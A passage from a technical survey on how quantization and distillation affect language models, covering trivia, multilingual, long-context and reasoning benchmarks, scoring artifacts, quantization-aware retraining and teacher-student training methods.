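Two other 1-bit files show that token agreement alone is a poor guide to test scores. The smallest file of Qwen3.8 27B has about 72% agreement and did no better than guessing on Migdał's science test. A different 1-bit file of Kimi K3 has 73.7% agreement, but *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports that it scored 92.5% on AIME, against 96% for the original, and 79.5% on MMLU, against 85%. The file's maker ran these tests and has not disclosed how it made the file, so the scores are weak evidence. The 330 GB file averages only 0.94 bits per weight, so the maker probably removed some weights entirely.

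### Rarely mentioned facts

Knowledge tests such as MMLU mostly cover textbook subjects, and even there Zhou and colleagues found larger losses at 3 bits than on commonsense tests. *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał's 2026 study for the company Quesma, tested more obscure facts. It used 55 quantized files of Qwen3.6 27B and 1,400 trivia questions in seven tiers of difficulty. One question in the easiest tier asks for the name of the strait between Sicily and mainland Italy, and one in a much harder tier asks when the Norwegian Olympic Museum opened. The original model answered 99.5% of the easiest tier correctly, 38% of the fourth and 3% to 4% of the last two.

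Files above 20 GB, which use about 5 bits or more, did as well as the original. The 3-bit files lost some knowledge and the 2-bit files lost more, starting with obscure facts. Within this one model, scores fell as KL rose (a correlation of −0.98). KL can therefore be a good guide to the relative quality of one model's files, but the same KL may correspond to a different level of quality in another model.

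Quantization still preserves knowledge better than using a model with fewer weights, at least down to about 4 bits. Across different models, scores on this test rise by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in weights, so a model with a third as many weights would score about 8 points lower. A good 4-bit file is about a third of the original's size and scores nearly as well. At lower bit-widths, quality falls faster as the file shrinks than it would if the same reduction came from using a smaller trained model.

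A test of biographies seems to show the opposite. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) asked models to write about 100 people and checked the facts. The 4-bit copies lost 1.3 to 2.1 points on average, and the largest losses, up to 3.7 points, were on the people mentioned most often. The original models already got few facts right about the obscure people, so those scores had little room to fall. The two results are consistent if the facts at greatest risk are those a model has only partly learned.

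Some of the biography loss also came from responses that contained no checkable facts. Llama-3.1-70B gave such responses 52% of the time when quantized to NF4, the 4-bit format in bitsandbytes, compared with 29% for the original. The copy may still have held some of the missing facts, and might have given them if the question had been worded differently.

### Languages other than English

Quantization can harm small models much more in other languages than in English. When Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, used GPTQ to quantize models with under 4 billion weights to 3 bits, perplexity worsened two to four times as much outside English. In languages with non-Latin scripts, a small correction for each language removed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity but recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost test accuracy, so perplexity overstated how well the correction worked.

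*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) covered 55 language pairs and five models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The larger models translated most pairs well even at low bit-widths. Models under 10 billion weights did worse, especially in languages with little training text, which they sometimes could no longer translate into English.

A test's wording can affect the measured loss as much as its language does. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), the 4B version of Qwen 3.5 lost 1.00% on everyday-reasoning questions written in Swahili, but 11.65% on questions translated into it. A study that used only translated questions would overstate the damage to the model's Swahili.

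As with reasoning, some of the loss may come from the choice of calibration text. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that perplexity was lowest with a multilingual calibration set.

### Long inputs

Mekala and colleagues also tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, on long inputs. The main task was to find facts hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the length of a novel. Averaged over all the study's tasks, the 8-bit copies lost less than 1 point, while the 4-bit copies lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4. Losses grew with the length of the text, and at 128,000 tokens the average loss for a 4-bit method reached 23%.

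Most of NF4's average loss may come from one model. The NF4 copy of Llama-3.1-70B lost 32 points overall and 59 on a multilingual version of the search task, while Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6 on that task with the same method. If the five models count equally, the Llama copy accounts for 6.4 points of the 6.9-point average loss. It probably distorts the language results too. On the multilingual task, the 4-bit copies lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, but NF4 lost 14 in other widely used languages, and the Llama copy's 59-point loss could account for most of that. AWQ's loss of 4.7 points in Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil is more typical.

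Some later studies also found large losses on long inputs:

- In *CAGE* (2025), Llama 3.1-8B averaged 88.3 on RULER, a standard set of long-input tasks. A 4-bit GPTQ copy averaged 65.1, and one made by simple rounding averaged 41.5. The copies had also gone through fine-tuning, which may explain part of the drop.
- *AlignQuant* (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B to look up lines in texts of 39 different lengths. The AWQ copy was close to the original on short texts, but at 51,000 tokens it found 31% of the lines and the original found 48%.

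By contrast, Red Hat's *How well do quantized models handle long context tasks* (2024) reports that quantized models matched their originals in nearly 200,000 evaluations, also on RULER. Red Hat is a vendor with an interest in this result, but the result doesn't contradict the small losses that Mekala and colleagues found with 8-bit methods and AWQ. Long inputs seem to be a problem mainly for poorly made 4-bit copies.

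The reason length matters is less clear. Mekala and colleagues suggest that errors build up in the numbers that encode each token's position. Rababah (2026) found in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that quantization disturbs the query and key weights more than the other attention weights. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, so errors there could make the model miss a fact in a long text.

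Whoever runs the copy can also choose to quantize the attention cache, which adds a separate loss. *D-Quant* (2026) reports that when an existing method cut Qwen3-8B's cache to 2.25 bits per number, the model's RULER score fell from 94.7 to 84.2 at 4,000 tokens and from 72.1 to 33.8 at 128,000. The paper's own method lost less than 1 point on average at nearly the same precision.

### Effects of the scoring method

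Researchers usually attribute any difference between a copy's score and the original's to quantization. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, split the difference in two:

measured change = true change + change in the test's own error

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are biased both before and after quantization. A detector that catches 80% of the biased answers flags 16% of all answers. If the quantized copy phrases its biased answers differently and the detector catches only 60% of them, the detector flags 12% of all answers, and quantization appears to have reduced bias. A detector with the same error rates on both models could understate a real change, but could not show a change where there was none.

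The team's most striking example is SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 questions that ask for the true one of two answers. The table gives the change in accuracy between the 16-bit original and its NF4 copy:

| How the evaluator picks the model's answer | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Highest average probability per token of the answer text | +9.8 points |
| Highest total probability of the answer text | +0.8 points |
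| Most probable letter, A or B | −13.6 points |
| Most probable letter, averaged over both orders of the answers | −7.3 points |

(The first two rules work with logarithms of the probabilities.) The model, questions and weights are the same in every row.

One reason is that small models often favor an answer's position. The true answer always comes first in this dataset, so SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% by letter, but 0.5% when the researchers reversed the order. With NF4, five of the eight models tested chose the first option more often and three chose it less often, which can look like a gain or loss of knowledge. The two kinds of scoring still disagreed after the team averaged over every order, so position is only part of the explanation. Under the first rule in the table, ten changes in accuracy were statistically significant, but only one held up under both of the other rules that score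 the answer text.

The way software groups questions can also change a model's answers. With an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, regrouping the questions changed 0.8% to 6.4% of answers. In two models, this was more than quantization itself had changed. A count of flips at 8 bits can therefore include some caused only by the grouping. Regrouping had almost no effect with NF4, because it leaves activations at 16 bits.

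Some effects remained after these checks, including a fall in refusals of harmful requests at 4 bits, though its size depended on the detector. The study covers only models under 2 billion weights and two bitsandbytes formats, so the problem may be smaller in large models. The study still raises doubt about the flips Hua and colleagues found in multiple-choice answers, because they picked answers by the first rule in the table. The losses on long inputs are harder to attribute to this problem, because in those search tasks the model must write out the hidden fact, and the evaluator accepts only an exact match.

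## Can further training repair a compressed model?

Further training can repair much of the damage from quantization. At 4 bits, it usually brings a copy to within a few points of the original. At 3 bits, it recovers roughly half of the lost score, and at 2 bits, it can turn a useless copy into a usable but clearly weaker model. Most of the experiments below used a few hundred million to a few billion tokens of training text, far fewer than the trillions used to train a modern model.

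### Training with the rounding simulated

Post-training quantization rounds a finished model's weights without further training. Quantization-aware training keeps training the model while simulating the rounding, so that the weights move to values that still work once rounded. This is difficult because training makes many tiny adjustments, and rounding erases them. If a weight can only be 0.2 or 0.3, adding 0.004 to 0.2 gives 0.204, which rounds back to 0.2.

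The standard solution is to keep a full-precision version of every weight during training. Suppose one weight's full-precision value is 0.24 and the quantization levels are 0.1 apart.

1. The software rounds 0.24 to 0.2 and runs the model on some text with the rounded weight.
2. It measures the error in the model's predictions and computes the gradient, which is how that error would change if the rounded weight were slightly larger.
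3. It applies the adjustment to the full-precision weight, as if the rounding were not there. With an adjustment of 0.004, 0.24 becomes 0.244.
4. It repeats this with more text. After three such adjustments the full-precision weight is 0.252, which rounds to 0.3, so the rounded weight finally changes.

When training ends, the developer stores the rounded weights and no longer needs the others.

The third step is an approximation called the straight-through estimator. A graph of rounded values against unrounded ones is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so the true gradient is zero and training would stop. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, give the usual rule, which amounts to

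gradient for w = gradient for quant(w) if w is within the range of the levels, otherwise 0

The simulation should match the software that will run the copy. For example, some programs merge several weight matrices and give them one shared scale, so *QATFactory* uses the shared scale during training too. The method also needs far more memory than running the copy, because the full-precision weights must stay in memory throughout training.

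### The original as teacher

In ordinary quantization-aware training, the model learns to predict the next token of example texts, as it did in its original training. A variant uses the original model as a teacher for the quantized copy. Both models process the same text, and training updates only the copy to reduce the KL divergence between their predictions.

Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared the two approaches in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*. They retrained a model with 49 billion weights in NVFP4, the 4-bit format described earlier, on about 0.3 billion tokens. On held-out text, the model retrained by the ordinary method matched the original's prediction error (0.408), but its KL divergence from the original was 0.311. Training with the original as teacher gave a slightly higher error (0.416) and a divergence of only 0.004.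 Ordinary training had therefore produced a noticeably different model that predicted the held-out text as well as the original did.

The scores below are for AIME 2025.

| Model | Original | 4 bits, not retrained | 4 bits, ordinary training | 4 bits, original as teacher | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49B) | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 0.3 billion |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9B) | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 | 6 billion |
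| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7B) | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 0.8 billion |

Ordinary training lowered AceReason's score by another 12.6 points. The model had learned math and code through reinforcement learning, and the example texts came from an earlier stage of its training, so they probably pulled it back toward its earlier behavior. Training the model to match a teacher's predictions avoids this because those predictions reflect everything the teacher has learned, whatever text is used. With a teacher, retraining AceReason on code alone restored its math score as well as retraining on both math and code, and retraining on random tokens did no serious harm.

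Retraining did not always fully repair the model. Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion weights, fell from 72.1 to 68.9 on LiveCodeBench when compressed and remained there after 2.5 billion tokens of retraining. The results may also slightly overstate the recovery, because Xin and colleagues saved many versions during training and picked the one that scored best on the benchmarks they report.

Other developers now use the same approach. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model whose 4-bit and 5-bit copies were less accurate than the BF16 original. Its developers used the original to retrain them on a sample of 10 billion tokens.

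### Can a 4-bit copy beat its original?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReQAT*, report 4-bit copies that outscore their originals. They first looked for the tokens at which quantized reasoning goes wrong, and found that these are mostly tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as digits and operators. The copy still ranks the right token first, but it gives the alternatives a little more probability, and the software picks tokens with some randomness. If the original gives the right digit a probability of 99.9% and the copy gives it 99.7%, a wrong digit becomes three times as likely. In a long trace, one wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

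Using the original model's choices for only these near-certain tokens recovered much of the lost accuracy, while using them for only the uncertain tokens helped little. This fits the earlier point that a 4-bit copy can change many tokens and still reason well.

ReQAT first fine-tunes the BF16 model on math reasoning traces, then continues with quantization-aware training on some of the same traces, adding a reward for confidence at the near-certain tokens. The table shows AIME-120 scores for the 14B Qwen student of DeepSeek-R1, with weights in MXFP4 and activations at 16 bits. Each kind of training used 350 million tokens, and ReQAT used 70 million of its tokens for the quantization-aware stage.

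| Version | AIME-120 |
| --- | --- |
| BF16 original | 56.8 |
| BF16 original, fine-tuned on the same data | 64.8 |
| 4 bits, not retrained | 50.4 |
| 4 bits, ordinary quantization-aware training | 62.3 |
| 4 bits, ReQAT | 68.0 |

Most of the copy's lead over the original comes from the extra training data, which also improved the BF16 model by 8 points. The copy scored 68.0 and the BF16 model trained on the same data scored 64.8, a gap too small to be sure of on 120 problems. The 8B Llama student, with weights, activations and attention cache all at 4 bits, did less well. It scored 41.9, above the original's 36.7 but well below the fine-tuned BF16 version's 48.8.

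Lee and colleagues also tried using a teacher, but the copy scored only 54.3, compared with 62.3 after ordinary training. The apparent conflict with NVIDIA's results arises because the two methods have different aims. A copy trained to match the original is unlikely to surpass it, and 54.3 is close to the original's 56.8. Ordinary training can also teach the model something new, which helps if the new examples are good and hurts if they are worse than the model's own output.

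### Models released at 4 bits

A developer can also include the rounding in the model's training, before release. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* (November 2025) reports that the company used quantization-aware training during post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and reason. The expert weights are 4-bit integers, and the company measured all its published scores at that precision. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) gives the model's size as about 594 GB, compared with just over 1 TB for its predecessor, which has the same number of weights in an 8-bit format.

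Kimi K3 also underwent quantization-aware training, starting at the supervised fine-tuning stage, with weights in MXFP4 and activations at 8 bits, according to Moonshot's 2026 announcement. Only the routed experts, each of which processes only some tokens, have 4-bit weights, according to an inventory in VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a converted version of the model. The attention layers and the experts that every token uses have higher precision.

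The original files of these models are 4-bit, so converting them to BF16 would make them larger without making them more precise. They already include the roughly fourfold saving that people expect from quantizing a BF16 model. K2 Thinking is about 3.4 times smaller than it would be in BF16, so another 4-bit copy would save almost nothing. Even the 2.5-bit file of Kimi K3 described earlier is only 45% smaller than its original.

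It also changes the baseline for measuring retention. Moonshot published no 16-bit scores for K2 Thinking, so outsiders can't tell how much capability, if any, the model lost by using the 4-bit format.

Changing from one 4-bit format to another seems to lower benchmark scores only slightly. VESSL converted Kimi K3's experts from MXFP4 to 4-bit integers and measured 92.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with Moonshot's published 93.5%. The official release of Kimi K2.6 also has 4-bit weights, and *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* reports that converting them by simple rounding lowered the MMLU score from 89.62% to 89.05%.

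Other large models still come with a BF16 original. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion weights and takes up about 758 GB in BF16. Quantizing both its weights and activations to 4 bits after training lowered its average over three benchmarks by 0.74 points. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the average did not fall, so 4-bit weights may need no retraining at that size. But the two smallest models in the family, with 3.7 and 0.9 billion weights, lost 6.9 and 5.3 points in their 4-bit files.

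Closed developers may also train their models to run at 4 bits, though this is an inference from what open-weight developers do. If so, the file they have to protect is already several times smaller than you would expect from the number of weights.

### Retraining at 3 and 2 bits

Shrinking a 4-bit original much further requires going to 3 bits or fewer. The retraining experiments at those bit-widths use much smaller models than Kimi, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen at Kimi's scale.

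Lv and colleagues combined the steps that worked best in their tests. They started from a GPTQ copy, trained it with the original model as its teacher, and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. The teacher stage ran for 6,000 steps of 32 math examples each. The scores are averages over AIME-120, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Original | 3 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, retrained | 2 bits, GPTQ | 2 bits, retrained |
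| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.1 | 12.6 | 31.7 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | 38.1 | 43.3 | 5.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 6.2 | 41.9 |

Retraining recovered 47% to 67% of the loss at 3 bits and 37% to 55% at 2 bits. The 2-bit figures are averages, and results differed sharply between subjects. Retraining raised the 2-bit Qwen3-4B from 4.8% to 78.3% on MATH-500, where the original scores 95.3%, but its LiveCodeBench score stayed at zero, compared with 48.4% for the original. It scored 25.4% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as random guessing. The two smaller models also scored zero on LiveCodeBench and about 25% on GPQA Diamond.

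The results from testing each step separately match NVIDIA's findings about teachers. After simple rounding to 3 bits, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.5 on the three math tests with ordinary training and 73.6 with the original model as teacher. For the 1.5B student, which had learned to reason from examples rather than reinforcement learning, the difference was smaller, with scores of 53.1 and 55.5.

Training with a teacher nearly closed the gap between the two quantization methods. Before retraining, the 1.5B model averaged 10.4 with simple rounding and 52.4 with GPTQ, but afterward the two versions were only a point apart. Reinforcement learning then added another point or two. Without that earlier training, reinforcement learning raised the simply rounded copy only from 10.4 to 10.8, because a model that is hardly ever right produces very few answers to reward.

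More varied training text seems to bring back more varied skills. *Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs* used reasoning examples in math, code and science. Its first stage adjusted the model one block of layers at a time, on a mixture that was one-fifth general web text. The second stage trained only the scales, mostly on 328 million tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

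| Test | Original | 3 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, retrained | 2 bits, GPTQ | 2 bits, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 2.8 | 80.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.0 | 39.4 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (a revised MMLU) | 87.3 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 6.4 | 72.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.6 | 46.8 | 47.5 | 5.2 | 34.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.5 | 76.9 | 78.8 | 8.7 | 59.3 |
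| Average | 80.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 4.6 | 55.1 |

At 2 bits, the retrained copy kept 86% of the original's MATH-500 score but only 39% of its LiveCodeBench score. It kept 26% of the GPQA Diamond score after correction for guessing, although the uncorrected figure in the table is higher than the one for programming. The 4B model scored 19.5% on LiveCodeBench at 2 bits, while a copy of the same model trained with the math-only recipe scored zero. The code in the training data is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two recipes also differ in other ways.

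Even after retraining, a 2-bit copy can perform worse than a smaller model that takes up about the same space at 4 bits. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B and the 2-bit Qwen3-8B each take up roughly 2 GB if every weight is quantized. Without any retraining, the 4-bit 4B model averaged about 75 on the same tests and beat even the retrained 3-bit 8B model. Someone choosing among public models is therefore usually better off with the smaller model at 4 bits, though this isn't an option for someone who has only one large model.

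Retraining may also undo heavier compression. In January 2026, researchers reported that a 1.5B-parameter model compressed about 16-fold regained nearly all of its MMLU score after retraining, though they showed this only on small models.

### When a 2-bit model cannot stop

Some of the loss at 2 bits comes from models that never finish their responses. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, read the traces of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B after 2-bit GPTQ quantization and found two common failures. In one, the model loops without reaching an answer. In the other, it reaches an answer, often the right one, then keeps checking and restating it until it runs out of tokens. Raising the token limit for the 2-bit Qwen3-32B made its traces much longer but hardly raised its score on GPQA Diamond.

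The tested remedy involves no training. The 16-bit original writes a short plan, the 2-bit copy follows it, and software checks for any 20-token sequence that appears four times within the last 1,024 tokens. When it finds one, the software accepts the copy's answer if the copy has already given one. Otherwise, the original solves the problem from the beginning.

| Model and test | Original | 2 bits | 2 bits with help |
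| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 66.2 | 42.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2026 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, WinoGrande | 88.5 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 76.2 |

The last column overstates what the 2-bit copy can do, because the original solved some of the problems. In the group of tests where the copies had collapsed, the combined system ran only 2% to 8% faster than the original alone, which suggests that the original did most of the problem-solving. Someone who has only the 2-bit file can still stop a loop and accept an answer that has already appeared, but can't turn to the original when no answer has appeared.

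The help made almost no difference on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about which person or thing a sentence refers to. The 32B copy nearly always finished its reasoning there but chose the wrong answer more often. Stopping loops can't fix those errors, so fixing them would probably take retraining or more bits.

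## How does a student model learn from a teacher, and what limits it?

A developer can train a student on the teacher's probabilities for every token, on text the teacher wrote, or on the teacher's scores for text the student wrote. These methods need different kinds of access to the teacher, and the student learns much faster with some than with others. How capable the student becomes also depends on its size and earlier training, on the prompts, and on the teacher's mistakes.

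### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The classic form of distillation reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, as in the retraining of quantized copies described above. In the formula, p is now the teacher's probability and q the student's. Suppose only three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

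KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2)

= 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

(A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Each training step changes the student's score for a token in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, so here the changes are proportional to +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For Qwen3.8 27B, that is 248,320 numbers at every position, or about 0.5 MB at 16 bits each, though developers can save most of that space by storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, point out two bigger obstacles. Companies with closed models often don't release these probabilities, and models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities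 don't correspond. The method therefore mostly suits a developer who has the teacher's weights and a student from the same family.

### Learning from the teacher's text

The second method is ordinary fine-tuning on answers and reasoning traces that the teacher generated. It needs only the text, so it also works with a closed model offered through a commercial service. To teach reasoning, developers usually run the teacher on questions with known answers, discard the wrong attempts, and train the student on the rest.

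Text contains much less information per position than a full set of probabilities. In the example above, the student sees only the one token that the teacher happened to pick:

| What the student trains on | Push on first token | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher's full probabilities | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| First token (70% of the time) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Second token (20%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
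| Third token (10%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Over many samples, the pushes in the last three rows average to exactly those in the first row, so both methods train the student toward the same target. But a single sample pushes the most likely token down 30% of the time. A sample carries 0.80 nats of information on average, all of it about which token came up, so it doesn't show that the second token is twice as likely as the third. Estimating the 0.7 to within about 5 percentage points would take around 100 samples from the same context, and a student normally sees each context only once.

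Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes another weakness. The student trains on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation it wasn't trained on, where it is more likely to make another mistake. The problem is worst in long outputs.

### Scoring the student's text

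On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the text. The teacher then reads it and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The score for a token is

score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student in the example writes the first token, the score is ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.34. If it writes the third, the score is ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. On average this reduces the reverse KL divergence, in which the student and teacher swap places in the formula. (Here it is 0.092 nats.)

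On-policy distillation scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one grade to a whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Qwen's developers, who got a better math score with on-policy distillation than with reinforcement learning and used about a tenth of the processor time. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) is an early paper on the method, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers now use it.

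This method needs an unusual kind of access to the teacher, which has to supply one probability for each token of text that another model wrote. A service that returns only its own answers, with or without their probabilities, can't do this.

The method also works poorly when the student almost never generates the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, the student will generate it about once in a thousand tries, so training rarely reinforces it. Computing the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary doesn't help much, because the push on each token is multiplied by the student's own probability. With only two possible tokens, the push toward the right one is about 0.009, compared with 0.9 for the ordinary KL.

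*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traces some failed training runs to such positions, where a strongly negative score makes the student's own choice less likely without teaching it the teacher's choice. All positions share the same weights, so the update also disturbs what the student learns at other positions. In one batch, the marker that ends a response had a score of −22.5 and accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 positions had on one another. If training discourages the student from stopping, the student can run on into repetitive text. The teacher's predictions may agree with the student's there, in which case measured agreement is high even though the output is useless.

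First fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text reduces the problem, because it makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's preferred tokens. Zhang and colleagues also switched to the ordinary KL wherever the student gave those tokens too little probability, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points on math and about 3 points on code.

### Problems the student never solves

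In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) sort the problems on which a student falls short of its teacher into two kinds. Knowledge gaps are problems that the teacher sometimes solves and the student never does, while precision gaps are problems that the student solves, but less reliably than the teacher. Before any distillation, they gave 7,496 math problems to two small Qwen3 students and to an 8B teacher that they had improved with reinforcement learning, and sampled eight answers per problem from each model.

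| Share of problems | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge gap | 23% | 7% |
| Precision gap | 54% | 36% |
| No difference | 19% | 49% |
| Student more reliable | 4% | 8% |

So the teacher could help mainly by making the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The true share of knowledge gaps is probably even smaller, because a student that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

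The two gaps need different training. On-policy distillation can make a right answer more common if the student already produces it occasionally, so Chen, Shao and colleagues use the reverse KL for precision gaps. When the student never solves a problem, its own attempts rarely contain the steps it needs, so they use the ordinary KL instead. They skip the remaining problems, where imitating the teacher could even do harm. This worked better on average than treating all problems alike.

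With standard on-policy distillation, the students inherited only part of the teacher's improvement. Reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's score on a set of competition problems by about 26 points, and the students gained 8 and 13 points. Across all eight test sets, the smaller student had a slightly smaller shortfall than the larger one despite having a larger share of knowledge gaps, so those gaps do not seem to explain the shortfall.

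### How many facts fit in a parameter

A student can also be too small to store all of the teacher's knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit by training models from scratch on invented biographies with randomly chosen birthdays, universities and employers. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate exactly how many bits it takes to store them. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

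At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A teacher with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, and an 8B student could hold less than 1% of that.

They also quantized the models with GPTQ. The models lost no capacity at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. This loss is much larger than the loss in real 4-bit copies on the trivia tests described above. The most likely reason is that these models were already storing as much as they could, while a model trained on ordinary text may have unused capacity.

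Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens and measured how many fewer bits it took to describe each sequence with the model than without it. This measure counts partial memories as well as facts the model can state when asked, which may explain some of the difference. Training at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not add storage.

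Better training doesn't seem to get around the limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions like those in the trivia test described above. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. At a given size, they rose by 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if knowledge followed the trend for reasoning skills, where newer small models keep catching up with older large ones. For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used per token.

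A reasoning method can be compact and apply to many problems, but a student has to store each fact, such as the year a museum opened, separately. On a test of such facts, scores change by about 16 points for each tenfold change in model size, as noted earlier. At that rate, a student a hundredth of the teacher's size would score about 32 points lower, however well it learned to reason.

### Prompts and the teacher's mistakes

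How varied the training prompts need to be depends on what the student is supposed to learn. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an 8B student was trained on a single math problem, with the teacher scoring 5,120 of its attempts. The student came close to the teacher's score on AIME. But the teacher was the same base model after reinforcement learning, so the student probably only needed to change how it used abilities it already had.

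Facts need far more coverage. DeepSeek-R1's students trained on 800,000 of its outputs. If each output mentioned ten facts, there would be 8 million mentions, enough to repeat 80,000 facts 100 times each. A student that already partly knows a fact may need fewer mentions than a model trained from scratch, but it won't learn a fact from the teacher if no prompt brings it up.

The student can also copy the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and the student imitates it perfectly, the distillation loss is zero, but the student still gets 20 wrong. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyzes small networks where the true rule depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. It proves that making this factor more important increases the student's error on the task but doesn't change the gap between student and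 teacher. The distillation loss can't reveal this problem, so a developer also has to test the student on the task. If the student matches the teacher and still fails, the problem lies in the teacher, and if it can't match the teacher, it may be too small.

A student can still outperform the teacher it imitates. In an experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the teacher scored 20.5% on grade-school math problems, and students of the same design and size started at 14.4% and finished above the teacher's score. Hara and Hino describe earlier theoretical work in which a student averages out a teacher's random errors, but it can't average out a gap that affects every answer the same way. Discarding wrong answers before training also helps, but only where the developer can check the answers.

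### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how these quantities trade off when a student learns from scratch by matching a teacher's full probabilities. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. "Loss" here is a model's average error in predicting the next token of real text, and lower is better. Their formula is

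L_S = L_T + F × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

F = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments, and the fit is accurate to within about 1%.

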